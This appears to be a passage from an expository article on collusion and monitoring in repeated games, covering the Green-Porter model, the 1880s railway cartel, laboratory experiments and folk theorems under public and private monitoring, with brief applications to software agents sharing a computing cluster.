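To collude optimally, the firms need to promise only the best equilibrium and the worst one available. In the example, a bad signal must lower the continuation value from 11,094 to about 10,929. The firms can arrange this with a public lottery that gives a 15 per cent chance of competing for ever and an 85 per cent chance of carrying on as before.

With a continuous price, the firms do not need the lottery, because they can make punishment rarer by lowering the trigger, which is also more efficient. With the bell curve above, the price falls below 130 about five times as often when a rival jumps to 112.5 as when both firms conform, but below 117 about twelve times as often. A mild punishment for every price below 130 therefore wastes more profit on false alarms than a severe punishment reserved for prices below 117. In a 1992 survey quoted in the blog post *green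 porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explained that a larger region with a milder punishment discriminates less well between good and bad behaviour.

Firms following the optimal scheme therefore produce only two quantities, the first-period outputs of the best and the worst equilibrium. The worst equilibrium can be harsher than competition, with outputs so high that each firm would prefer to cut back. A firm that cuts back raises the price, so a sufficiently low price is evidence that every firm is taking part in the punishment. The price war ends when such a price occurs, so it has no fixed length. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti established the preference for extreme values more generally in 1990, as Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) note in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*. Game theorists call this the bang-bang property.

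### A railway cartel

The best-known test of these ideas uses the Joint Executive Committee, an 1880s cartel that set the rates for carrying grain by rail from Chicago to the Atlantic coast and allotted each railway a share of the traffic. The cartel was legal because the Sherman Act did not yet exist. According to Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, it hired a consultant, Albert Fink, who collected detailed figures on each line's shipments out of Chicago. Its members could still cut rates secretly.

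Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used 328 weeks of railway data, from January 1880 to April 1886, to test whether prices had switched between collusion and competition. Costs and demand also move prices, so he had to separate their effects from those of a switch. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railways when the water was free of ice, which shifted demand for rail without changing the railways' costs. Porter used these shifts to estimate costs and inferred statistically which weeks belonged to a price war. He rejected the hypothesis that costs and demand alone explained the prices. Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression Models with Imperfect Sample Separation Information*, allowed for errors in the record of which weeks were wars and again found reversions to non-cooperative behaviour.

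*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reports price wars in 25 per cent of weeks by Porter's estimate, but 38 per cent by contemporary press reports. When Mariuzzo and Walsh repeat Porter's analysis, official rates are about 45 per cent higher in the weeks that the press described as cooperative, allowing for costs and season, and about 87 per cent higher in the weeks that the statistical procedure classifies as cooperative. The wars also came in clusters, with none in 1880 or 1883 but 26 weeks in each of 1881 and 1885, by Porter's estimates.

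It is less clear that the cartel colluded successfully between price wars. Consider a scale where 0 means pricing at cost and 1 means pricing like a monopolist. If prices fell to cost during the wars, Porter's figures imply about 0.34 for cooperative weeks, which is roughly what the railways would have charged in the one-shot game. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, allowed for demand shocks that persist from week to week and found that customers were more sensitive to price than Porter had estimated. A monopolist facing such customers would charge less, so the same rates were closer to the monopoly level, at about 0.85.

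Ellison also asked what set off the wars, which matters more for the theory. In Porter's estimation a war week could come at any time, whereas in Ellison's the wars formed continuous spells, as Green and Porter's model requires. Wars were somewhat more likely to start after unexpectedly low demand or after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the traffic, but these effects were only marginally significant and too weak to have deterred cheating. Ellison found signs of secret price cuts, which should not occur in the model. He suggests that the cartel may have been badly designed, or that he may have misdated the wars or missed a stronger trigger.

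Later studies disagree about what triggered the price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh find that the wars followed unexpected jumps in the New York grain price and that unusual market shares did not cause them. This does not fit easily with a model in which weak demand starts the wars. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, link rate cuts to demand shocks, the entry of new railways, and the approaching end of winter, when the lakes would reopen to ships. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) attributes the wars to the members' heavy debts and notes that the railway express cartel, whose members were all creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period.

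Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) offer a rival theory of price wars. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* explains that their firms can foresee demand and monitor one another perfectly, while Green and Porter's can do neither. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, cheating is most tempting during a boom, when there is more business to steal, so the cartel has to lower its margins then. Ellison found little sign of this among the railways and only "some support" for Green and Porter. The evidence for two pricing regimes is good, but there is much weaker evidence that the price wars were punishments calibrated to deter the railways from cheating.

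### Noise in the laboratory

Aoyagi and Fréchette controlled which signal players saw and how noisy it was, neither of which can be determined for the firms from historical data. They recruited 240 students at Ohio State University across 12 sessions and paired them anonymously to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player received 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 28 and the cooperator 15. After every round the game ended with probability 0.1, which corresponds to a δ of 0.9. When a game ended, the students played again with someone else.

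In most treatments, both students saw the same number, with random noise added, instead of each other's choices. The number averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. The experimenters varied the typical size of the noise with a parameter β. Payoffs stayed hidden until the end of each game, so the students could not use them to infer each other's choices during play. One control treatment had no signal, and in another the students saw each other's choices but changed partners after every round.

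Under the noise distribution used, a lone defection can make a low signal at most e^(2/β) times more likely, however low the players set their trigger. G is 3 and L is 9, so the break-even likelihood ratio is 1 + 3/9, or about 1.33. The table measures payoffs by the profit gain Δ, which is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at full cooperation.

| Treatment | Highest d/f | Highest Δ in theory | Average Δ observed |
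|---|---|---|---|
| No noise (β = 0) | unlimited | 1 | 0.845 |
| β = 1 | 7.39 | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| β = 4 | 1.65 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| β = 10 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.467 |
| No signal | 1 | 0 | 0.270 |
| New partner every round | – | 0 | 0.418 |

The false-alarm formula exactly reproduces the theoretical figures for β = 1 and β = 4. Observed payoffs fell with each increase in noise, and each fall was statistically significant. Cooperation began at about the same level in all treatments, but with experience students learned to cooperate more where the theory allows it and less where it does not.

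The theory predicts the levels less well. Students fell short of the predicted maximum when the signal was clear and exceeded it when the signal was poor. Punishment cannot explain all of the excess, since students with a new partner every round still reached 0.418. At β = 10 the result did not differ significantly from that baseline, which suggests that such a noisy signal added little or nothing. Aoyagi and Fréchette had chosen payoffs known to encourage cooperation, which probably raised all the figures. They add that occasional mistakes would lower payoffs where the best strategy is nearly always to cooperate and raise them where it is nearly always to defect.

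The students also used simpler punishments than the theory recommends. In most treatments, the best-fitting rule was to cooperate if the latest signal was above some level and defect otherwise. Under this rule, one good signal restores cooperation, so wars are neither permanent nor of fixed length. The exception was β = 4, where the data rejected this rule.

A later experiment, *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), compared perfect, public and private monitoring. People sustained cooperation under all three, and their strategies were more complex and more lenient with noisy signals than with perfect ones. Players who overlook a single bad signal but respond to several can still deter cheating, because cheating makes a run of bad signals more likely.

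## Knowing who deviated: attribution in shared systems with partial logs

Detecting a deviation requires only that the signals change when someone deviates, but attributing it requires that they change differently depending on who deviated. In a duopoly, a firm that has kept to its agreed output knows that if anyone cheated, it was its rival. But the rival may be just as sure that it did not cheat, and a low price gives the two firms no common evidence to settle the matter, so a price war punishes both. In a group of a hundred, even a member that knows it has conformed cannot tell which of the other 99 to suspect.

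### Two rank conditions

The folk theorem of Levine and colleagues for public signals relies on two conditions, one for detection and one for attribution. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, illustrates them with two partners who can work or shirk, and the duopoly illustrates them equally well. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 0.05 and the detection rate is 0.5. In the first arrangement, the firms see a single good or bad signal about the market. In the second, they both see two signals, one about each firm, and neither firm can affect the signal about its rival. The table gives the probability of each result.

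| Who deviates | Single signal: good | Single signal: bad | Separate signals: neither bad | Only A's bad | Only B's bad | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.025 |

Individual full rank is a condition on one player at a time. While the other players conform, each of that player's actions gives a row of signal probabilities, and the condition holds if no row is a weighted combination of the other rows. This rules out disguises such as Bob's coin toss between two actions. Both arrangements in the table satisfy the condition.

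Pairwise full rank applies to two players' lists combined. The lists share the row in which both players conform, which is counted once, and again no row may be a combination of the others. The single signal fails this condition because the rows for A and B are identical. The separate signals meet it because each player's deviation mostly produces bad signals about that player.

Pairwise full rank requires at least as many possible signals as the two players' total number of actions minus one. The game in the table needs three signals, while two pricing programs with 15 outputs each need 29. Wolitzky notes that a weaker condition is enough when players know their own payoffs. According to the blog post *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin* (2010), almost every game has a suitable combination of actions once there are as many public outcomes as any two players have actions in total. But having many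 possible signals does not guarantee attribution. A market price can take hundreds of values, yet if the firms sell identical products, an extra unit from A moves it exactly as much as an extra unit from B.

In a shared computing system, attribution often fails only between certain pairs of users. If a log records the account behind each request and two agents share an account, the log can be used to distinguish them from everyone else but not from each other. The same problem arises if one agent can submit requests in another's name. Overuse by A and a forgery by B in A's name then leave the same entry, so a reader of the log can tell that someone deviated but not whether it was A or B.

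### Moving profit instead of destroying it

With the single signal, the firms have to respond to bad news by lowering both firms' future profits. Making A compensate B would discourage A from cheating, but B would gain from every bad signal and could produce one by cheating itself. The firms therefore cannot avoid the false-alarm loss of 156 each per period. Wolitzky argues that his two partners also face this kind of loss, even under strategies that treat them differently.

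When there is a separate signal about each firm, the firms can compensate each other. Suppose each firm pays its rival 3,125 whenever the signal about it is bad. Deviating raises the chance of having to pay by 0.45, which costs 1,406 on average and cancels the deviation gain. False alarms still make each firm pay an average of 156 per period, but it receives the same average amount from its rival, so its average profit stays at 11,250. A firm that refuses to pay faces permanent competition, which at δ = 0.95 costs it 23,750, so it prefers to pay.

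Rivals who want to avoid suspicious payments can shift sales from one firm to another instead. After a bad signal about A, A could produce 74 and B 76, instead of 75 each. The price stays at 150 and their joint profit is unchanged, but A earns 150 less per period and B earns 150 more. At a weekly δ of 0.998, about 22 weeks of this is enough to deter A from deviating.

Patience matters here because it keeps the shift small. A large shift makes deviating more profitable. A firm restricted to 50 units while its rival produces 100 would gain 2,500 by deviating, instead of 1,406. In many games, moving profit from one player to another also wastes some of it, but small shifts waste very little. As δ approaches 1, the shift needed in any one period shrinks and the waste disappears. This is why players can reach full efficiency in the limit in Levine and colleagues' result, whereas firms that can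 only punish everyone at once cannot.

Unlike a price war, compensation gives B a reason to want bad signals about A. This is harmless only as long as B cannot produce them.

### A shared cluster with only a total

In a constructed example, ten agents share a computing cluster, and each is supposed to use 100 units of capacity per period. Each agent's actual use varies independently around its target with a standard deviation of 10. The log records only the total, which therefore has a standard deviation of about 32. An agent that cheats gains G by raising its target by 32 units, which raises the expected total by one standard deviation. If cooperation breaks down, every agent loses L per period, and we assume L equals G.

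Suppose an alarm sounds when the total is two standard deviations above normal. The false-alarm rate f is 0.023 and the detection rate d is 0.159. Since nobody can tell who caused an alarm, all the agents are punished, and false alarms reduce each agent's payoff by G × f/(d − f), or 0.17G per period.

With a hundred agents, the standard deviation of the total rises to 100, so 32 extra units shift the total by only about a third of a standard deviation. The false-alarm rate of the same alarm is unchanged, but d falls to 0.046. The loss rises to 0.97G, so cooperation is worth hardly more to the agents than no cooperation.

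Raising the alarm threshold reduces the loss but requires a harsher punishment, as lowering the trigger price does. For a hundred agents, the ratio d/f rises from 2.0 at a threshold of two standard deviations to 2.7 at three and 3.6 at four.

| Agents | Alarm level (standard deviations) | f | d | Loss per agent per period | Punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.17G | 7G |
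| 10 | 3 | 0.0013 | 0.023 | 0.06G | 47G |
| 100 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.97G | 43G |
| 100 | 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0036 | 0.59G | 437G |
| 100 | 4 | 0.00003 | 0.00011 | 0.38G | 12,000G |

In the last row, cooperation is worth 0.62G per period to each agent after accounting for false alarms. Even without discounting, an agent would have to go without cooperation for more than 19,000 periods to lose 12,000G.

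The example depends on the noise being independent across agents. If the only noise came from a faulty meter on the whole cluster, with a standard deviation of 32 regardless of the number of agents, one agent's overuse would be as easy to detect among a hundred agents as among ten.

### A few names instead of every total

Now suppose the log records the name and use of one randomly chosen agent each period instead of the total. Like the log of totals, it has one entry per period. An extra 32 units is more than three standard deviations of a single agent's use, so an alarm set at two standard deviations catches 88 per cent of overuse in the periods when the log records the overusing agent. After an alarm, only the named agent loses its cooperative profit, and the others carry on.

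Less frequent checks reduce f and d in the same proportion, so their ratio stays at about 39, and a conforming agent loses only about 0.03G per period to false alarms, however rarely it is checked. Rarer checks again require a harsher punishment, but the required patience grows far more slowly than with an alarm on the total. In the next table, the harshest punishment is the permanent loss of L, and the alarm on the total is set at the level that requires the least patience.

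| Agents | Lowest δ: total logged every period | Lowest δ: one random agent logged every period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.840 | 0.923 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| 1,000 | over 0.9999999999999 | 0.9992 |

With ten agents, the total can support cooperation at a lower discount factor than the named entries can, but at that discount factor it wastes 0.38G per agent. With a hundred, the named entries support cooperation at a lower discount factor and waste less. With a thousand, only the named entries work, and only for agents who interact often enough. If the operator can log every agent in randomly chosen periods, group size stops mattering. At δ = 0.95, logging one period in 15 is sufficient for ten agents or a thousand.

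### How much information a large group needs

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which a public signal shows only whether anybody defected. If players never make mistakes, this signal can support cooperation in a group of any size, because any defection changes it. But if each player occasionally defects by accident, somebody in a large group nearly always does, so the signal nearly always shows a defection and one more almost never changes it.

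Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the information in a log by its channel capacity C, a standard quantity in information theory. It is the largest amount by which the log can reduce uncertainty about what the individual players did. Their argument has three steps. A player can influence the signal only to the extent that the signal carries information about that player. When the noise is independent across players, the information about each of them adds up to no more than C. The average player's influence is therefore limited by C/N, where N is the number of players. Combining this with their earlier bound on incentives gives

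average deviation gain ≤ constant × √[δ/(1 − δ) × C/N],

where the constant depends on the noise and the range of payoffs. If C/N is far below the discount rate, 1 − δ, the players must behave almost as they would in a single round.

A yes-or-no alarm carries at most one bit per period, whatever the size of the group. Market prices and the remaining stock of a shared resource are also single figures, so their capacity does not grow with N. Ratings on eBay or Airbnb have a total capacity that increases with the number of participants, because each seller or host has a separate record. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove that their condition is tight to within a factor of log N. Under random audits of named players, a folk theorem holds if (1 − δ) × N × log N is small compared with C.

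Their condition for cooperation is stricter under collective punishment. If the players' future payoffs always rise and fall together, 1/(1 − δ) must be exponentially large relative to N. More precise monitoring does not help, because even with a perfect record of individual results, the players can only decide whether to punish everyone. This is why, in the cluster, a thousand agents need a δ so close to 1 when only the total is logged.

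Real groups of this size seem to rely on records that name individual members. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90 per cent of Canadian output. It monitors each member's sales and can search sugar shacks, impound syrup, impose fines and ultimately have a farm seized, so no producer has to fear that one cheat will set off a general price war. But the federation has legal powers that a tacit arrangement lacks, so it illustrates the value of attribution better than collusion without an agreement.

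The amount of monitoring needed depends on how many players are tempted to deviate, which may be much smaller than the number in the group. In another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, one seller chooses the quality of a product for many buyers. Only the seller gains by cheating, so a record of the seller's choices is enough for any number of buyers. In a cluster where only a handful of agents could gain by taking more than their share, the log could leave out all the others.

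### When no log can help

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They borrow differential privacy, a condition computer scientists devised to protect individuals in published data. A signal satisfies it if one player's change of action can alter the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small amount γ. When ε and γ are close to zero, the signal hardly depends on any single player's action.

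They then ask what could stop a player from deviating in some period. The only deterrent is the change in its future payoff, which depends on the signal, and the signal barely responds. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, no player in equilibrium can be forgoing a one-period gain of more than

δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ).

If a log samples k out of n players at random, ε is zero and γ is k/n. At δ = 0.95, sampling one player in a thousand can deter gains of at most 0.019, about 2 per cent of the payoff range. This agrees with the cluster, where such a log needs a δ of 0.9992. For a fixed δ, the bound falls to zero as the group grows in several natural settings, including firms that see only a noisy market price and players who see a noisy count of how many took each action.

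Better analysis of the same log does not let the players get around the bound and identify who deviated, because any chart, forecast or suspicion score computed from a differentially private signal alone is itself differentially private. Combining several logs adds information, but two noisy totals still reveal little about any one member of a large group.

Pai and colleagues call their result an anti-folk theorem because it eliminates most of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows, including both cooperative equilibria and those with outcomes worse than the competitive benchmark. The two theorems do not conflict, because they take different limits. The folk theorem applies as the members of a fixed group become more patient, while the anti-folk theorem applies as the group grows and patience stays fixed.

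Some groups can cooperate without attribution when individual observations are exact. *Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes players who meet a random, anonymous partner each period and see only what that partner does. Each player cooperates until it meets a defector, then defects forever. Defection spreads from partner to partner until it reaches the player who started it, so nobody needs to identify that player. Because defection spreads almost exponentially, the threat can work in quite large groups. But a patient player who meets one defector may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread, which weakens the threat.

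Such schemes are also fragile if some players defect whatever happens. Sugaya and Wolitzky argue in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* that a large population almost certainly contains a few such players. If the punishment hits everyone about equally hard, the others do better to join the defectors. Cooperation survives only if the group can hold defectors to a lower payoff than the rest. In a shared system, faulty software could act like a committed defector, and a group that punished collectively would then be punishing itself most of the time.

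### Experiments with language-model agents

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that in GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of language-model agents harvest a renewable resource, most groups failed to preserve it. A resource can collapse without a failure of monitoring if demand exceeds what it can yield. The paper therefore calculates what a social planner could achieve, to check whether sustainable use was feasible.

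In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents compete and communicate while drawing on a shared biosphere. When they could observe their neighbours, they attacked one another more often, but they also preserved more of the biosphere and coexisted better. This could mean that the attacks served as targeted punishment, but agents who see their neighbours may also find them easier to exploit, or may learn sustainable habits from them.

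In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents harvest a resource that regrows between rounds. Each agent sees a short summary of what a few randomly chosen peers recently did and how they fared, and it can punish. This resembles the log of random names in the cluster, but the agents judge for themselves, in words and without a numerical limit, whether a peer has complied with the group's current norm. An agent could therefore see exactly what a peer took and still misjudge whether it deviated.

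None of these experiments appears to isolate attribution. Letting agents see their neighbours helps them assign blame, but it also gives them more information overall and examples to copy. A cleaner test would give some groups a noisy total and others a few log entries that name agents, keep the resource and the available punishments the same, and compare the results in groups of ten and a hundred. If the agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes, the named entries should matter far more in the larger groups.

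## When each agent keeps its own record

When all players see the same signal, even a noisy one, they can respond to it together, as Green and Porter's firms do when they start a price war. Under private monitoring, each player sees only its own signal, so the players have no common cue. Stigler's sellers faced this problem, and so do software agents that keep separate, partial logs of what the others do.

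When signals are private, a firm that receives a bad one has to infer both what its rival did and what its rival saw. The rival may have received a good signal and expect cooperation to continue, or it may have received a bad one and be about to punish. Without a shared history, neither firm knows whether the other thinks a punishment is due. Theorists also can't use their main tool, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's method of attaching a continuation value to each signal, because it requires every firm to see the same signal.

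### How grim trigger unravels

To keep the calculations short, suppose the duopolists can produce only 75 or 100. The table gives A's profit.

| | B produces 75 | B produces 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A produces 75 | 11,250 | 9,375 |
| A produces 100 | 12,500 | 10,000 |

Each firm receives a private signal about the other's output. The signal is bad 5 per cent of the time if the other firm produced 75 and 50 per cent of the time if it produced 100. The signals are conditionally independent, so for given outputs, A's signal carries no information about B's.

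Suppose both firms play grim trigger, each responding to its own first bad signal. A receives a bad signal after the first period, but it was certain that B would produce 75, so the signal must be a false alarm. B doesn't know about A's signal, and there is a 95 per cent chance that B's own signal was good. If A switches to 100, it will probably start a war that B was not expecting. If A keeps producing 75, collusion will probably survive. At δ = 0.95, A earns about 4,800 more in total discounted profit by ignoring the signal than by acting on it.

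B can make the same calculation and conclude that A will ignore a bad signal in the first period, so B can produce 100 in that period without being punished. Grim trigger is therefore not an equilibrium. A longer or harsher war would not help, because A would be even less willing to start one.

Firms in Green and Porter's model punish even when they know the alarm is false, because each expects the other to punish. With independent private signals, a firm that sees a bad signal has no reason to expect this. If the two firms' bad signals nearly always arrived together, the firm could infer that the other was about to punish and would want to punish too. Mailath and Morris proved a folk theorem for such "almost public" signals.

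Matsushima (1991) showed that the failure extends well beyond grim trigger when signals are independent. If players never randomise and never base their behaviour on information that is irrelevant to what their rivals will do, they play the one-shot equilibrium in every period. Sustaining collusion therefore requires relaxing at least one of these conditions.

### Making bad signals informative

The unravelling starts because A is certain that B produced 75. Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, removed that certainty by having players randomise. He proved that a repeated prisoner's dilemma has a nearly efficient equilibrium if signals are nearly exact, players are patient and the payoffs satisfy a further condition. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, calls this the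 first efficiency result for private monitoring.

The duopoly shows how randomising helps. Before the first period, each firm secretly tosses a weighted coin to choose between grim trigger and producing 100 for ever. Suppose signals are almost exact, with rare errors equally likely in either direction, and δ is 0.55. A firm is then indifferent between the two plans if it thinks there is a 69 per cent chance that its rival has chosen grim trigger, so each coin must select grim trigger with 69 per cent probability. A bad signal after the first period is now strong evidence that the rival is producing 100, and the firm that receives it wants to switch.

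A bad signal after a long run of good ones is more ambiguous. It may be a false alarm, or the rival may have had a false alarm one period earlier and already begun to punish. These two explanations are about equally likely, so the firm thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that its rival is still cooperating. Since this is below 69 per cent, it punishes.

The scheme would fail if the firms were more patient. At δ = 0.95, a firm would continue to cooperate even if it thought there was only a 3 per cent chance that its rival was cooperating, so it would ignore later bad signals. Patient firms can solve this with Ellison's trick, which splits their relationship into separate games, 13 in this case. They treat periods 1, 14, 27 and so on as one game, periods 2, 15, 28 and so on as another, and never let events in one game affect the others. The discount factor within each game is then 0.95¹³,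 or 0.513. This allows the coin to select grim trigger with 90 per cent probability, and average profit is about 11,100.

Obara (1999) used the same mixture of grim trigger and permanent defection. His result covers any two-player prisoner's dilemma if monitoring is almost perfect and symmetric. With many players, it holds for a range of discount factors.

These equilibria are hard to play. Each player has to keep revising its estimate of what its rival has seen, and the strategy works only if these estimates stay on the correct side of a threshold. Two firms that have never communicated would also have to settle on the same coin and the same division into 13 games.

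### Keeping the rival indifferent

Piccione (2002) and Ely and Välimäki (2002) found strategies that do not require players to estimate anything. *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) explains that in a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy would remain optimal even if the player knew its rival's private history. Players achieve this by adjusting their responses to keep each other indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every period.

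In the two-output duopoly with the original signals and δ = 0.95, both firms can begin at 75 and follow these rules:

| Own output this period | Signal about rival | Own output next period |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Good | 75 |
| 75 | Bad | 100 with probability 0.35, otherwise 75 |
| 100 | Good | 75 with probability 0.175, otherwise 100 |
| 100 | Bad | 100 |

To see where the probabilities come from, let V₇₅ be A's average profit per period from now on when B is currently producing 75, and let V₁₀₀ be the same average when B is currently producing 100. Let β be the probability that B switches from 75 to 100 after a bad signal, and γ the probability that it switches back to 75 after a good one.

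When B is producing 75, A gains 1,250 today by producing 100, but raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.45. A is indifferent if

(1 − δ) × 1,250 = δ × 0.45 × β × (V₇₅ − V₁₀₀).

When B is producing 100, A gains only 625 by doing the same, but lowers the chance of the good signal that could bring B back to 75. Here A is indifferent if

(1 − δ) × 625 = δ × 0.45 × γ × (V₇₅ − V₁₀₀).

Since A is indifferent, we can calculate its profit from either output. If A always produces 75 against a rival at 75, false alarms cost it 1,250 × 0.05/0.45 per period, so V₇₅ = 11,250 − 139 = 11,111. Against a rival at 100, the prospect of B's return adds 625 × 0.5/0.45 to the competitive profit, so V₁₀₀ = 10,000 + 694 = 10,694. The difference is 417, which gives β = 0.35 and γ = 0.175.

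If B follows these rules, A earns the same profit whatever strategy it uses. A therefore loses nothing by punishing B after a bad signal, even if it is sure the signal was a false alarm, and this is how the strategy avoids the unravelling. Coordination is imperfect because one firm often punishes while the other is still cooperating. In the long run, both firms produce 75 in only about 69 per cent of periods.

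The loss of 139 equals G × f/(d − f), with G now 1,250, so these firms do as well as firms that share a public signal of the same quality and can only punish jointly. They need a δ of at least 0.87, because a lower δ would require β to exceed one. More accurate signals reduce the loss, but more patience does not. Ely and Välimäki proved their folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma by letting the noise become very small.

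### Folk theorems and what they demand

Hörner and Olszewski (2006) extended the belief-free approach from the prisoner's dilemma to general games. They showed that players can attain any feasible payoffs above their floors if monitoring is close enough to perfect, δ is close enough to 1, and the set of feasible payoffs is rich enough to reward and punish each player separately. The players divide time into long blocks and are indifferent between a cooperative and a punishing strategy only at the start of each block. Within a block, they must follow a detailed plan.

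*Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2011; final version 2022) drops the requirement that signals be near-perfect. Its theorem holds for almost all games with any number of players, provided that each player has enough possible signals. Each player's payoff floor is set by the punishments that rivals can impose without randomising. The players need no messages or public lottery because they convey information through their actions. This is slow when actions are hard to observe, and it works only if all the players already understand the code.

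Private records therefore do not rule out collusion between sufficiently patient players. But both theorems hold the monitoring structure fixed as δ approaches 1, so they do not establish whether firms with a particular δ can collude. They also assume that each player knows the others' strategies. Players could meet this requirement more easily with a written agreement than through tacit collusion.

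Belief-free strategies also depend on knowing the discount factor exactly. In the duopoly, β is proportional to (1 − δ)/δ. If firms use the rules for δ = 0.95 but A's true δ is 0.96, A strictly prefers to produce 75 all the time, so B can produce 100 without being punished. If A's true δ is 0.94, A prefers to produce 100 all the time.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, examine which results still hold without this precision. A Blackwell equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium for every discount factor above some level. Under perfect monitoring, grim trigger is a Blackwell equilibrium in the two-output duopoly, since it is an equilibrium at any δ above 0.5. A folk theorem still holds, although some of the profit floors change.

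If signals are conditionally independent and every signal can occur whatever the players do, the only equilibrium under private monitoring in games such as the prisoner's dilemma is to repeat the one-shot equilibrium. The proof builds on Matsushima's and starts from the first period in which some player randomises or responds to its private record. Everyone's play before that period was fixed in advance, so with independent signals, no player's record contains any information about the others' records. A player whose action varies must be indifferent between its options at every high discount factor, which is possible only if the options earn the same profit in the current period. That never happens in a prisoner's dilemma, so no such period exists. Players therefore never respond to signals, and they defect in every period.

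The result does not extend to every game. In Cavounidis and colleagues' example of hawk-dove, where aggression is the better choice only against a peaceful rival, the one-shot game has an equilibrium in which each player is aggressive half the time. In the repeated game, players can be peaceful in odd periods and act on their private signals in even ones. A player that was peaceful in the odd period then expects its rival to be aggressive with probability one half in the even period, while a player that was aggressive will face aggression 17 times in 18. This works at any δ above 0.8.

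Conditional independence is also a special assumption, as they acknowledge. Firms that infer price cuts from their own sales usually face common demand shocks, which correlate their signals. Agents that sample each other's actions with separate random draws have independent records. But if the entries are exact, a record can never contain a deviation that did not happen, so the theorem's other condition fails.

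### Reports in place of a shared log

Players can restore a shared history by telling one another what they have seen and basing future play on these public reports, but this gives them a reason to lie. A firm may prefer to report a good signal if reporting a bad one would start a costly price war, and a firm that receives compensation for reporting bad signals about its rival may invent them.

Compte (1998) and Kandori and Matsushima (1998) proved folk theorems for players who can exchange reports of what they saw. Awaya and Krishna (2019) write in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* that these theorems' conditions on detecting deviations can hold only with at least three players. A third player, C, helps because it can report on a dispute between A and B. If its report leads A to compensate B, C neither gains nor loses, so it has no reason to misstate what it saw.

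These results show that communication is sufficient for cooperation, but Sugaya's theorem implies that very patient players can often cooperate without it. Awaya and Krishna therefore hold the discount factor fixed and ask what players can earn without communicating. They measure the quality of monitoring by η, the most that one player can change the probability of any set of the others' signals by changing its own action. With one good signal and one bad, η is d − f.

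Their bound comes from considering a player who deviates to the same action for ever. Compare its actual rivals with imaginary ones who never react but choose each action as often as the equilibrium would have led them to. The actual rivals can treat the deviator differently only to the extent that their signals change, so the punishment they can inflict is at most

ε = M × 2ηδ²/(1 − δ),

where M is the largest payoff in absolute value. Without communication, the players' average payoffs must therefore come from some pattern of play in which no player could gain more than ε per period by committing to a single action in advance.

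In the two-output duopoly, subtracting 10,937.5 from every profit leaves the incentives unchanged and reduces M to 1,562.5. At δ = 0.95, the firms can't sustain outputs of 75 each in every period unless η is at least 0.022. If η is 0.001, no strategy can give them average profits above about 10,170 each. At a weekly δ of 0.998, the bound allows full collusion once η reaches about 0.0008, so the lack of communication is a serious obstacle only if the signals are very poor or the firms are fairly impatient.

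One of Awaya and Krishna's examples shows how communication can help players cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other loses 1. Each player receives one of two signals, which are equally likely whatever either player does, so η is zero and players who don't communicate always defect. But the two players' signals nearly always match if both cooperate, and match only half the time otherwise.

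The players now announce their signals after each period and cooperate as long as all past announcements have matched. A player who defects faces a 50 per cent chance of a mismatch whatever it announces. A player who has cooperated expects its true signal to match, so lying would only make punishment more likely. If cooperators' signals fail to match in 0.2 per cent of periods and δ is 0.95, each player earns about 1.93.

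Such correlation can occur in markets. In an earlier model by Awaya and Krishna, two sellers' sales move together when their prices are similar and diverge when one undercuts the other. Each seller sees only its own sales, which rise and fall for many reasons, but comparing both sellers' sales can reveal a price cut that neither seller's sales would show alone.

Talk does not help with every kind of signal. Awaya and Krishna reverse the example so that the signals match only when both players defect. A player can then defect and announce a signal at random, which produces the same pattern of matches as honest cooperation, so the players cannot sustain cooperation. In another of their examples, players can use their private signals to coordinate, and they cooperate without talking even though η is zero.

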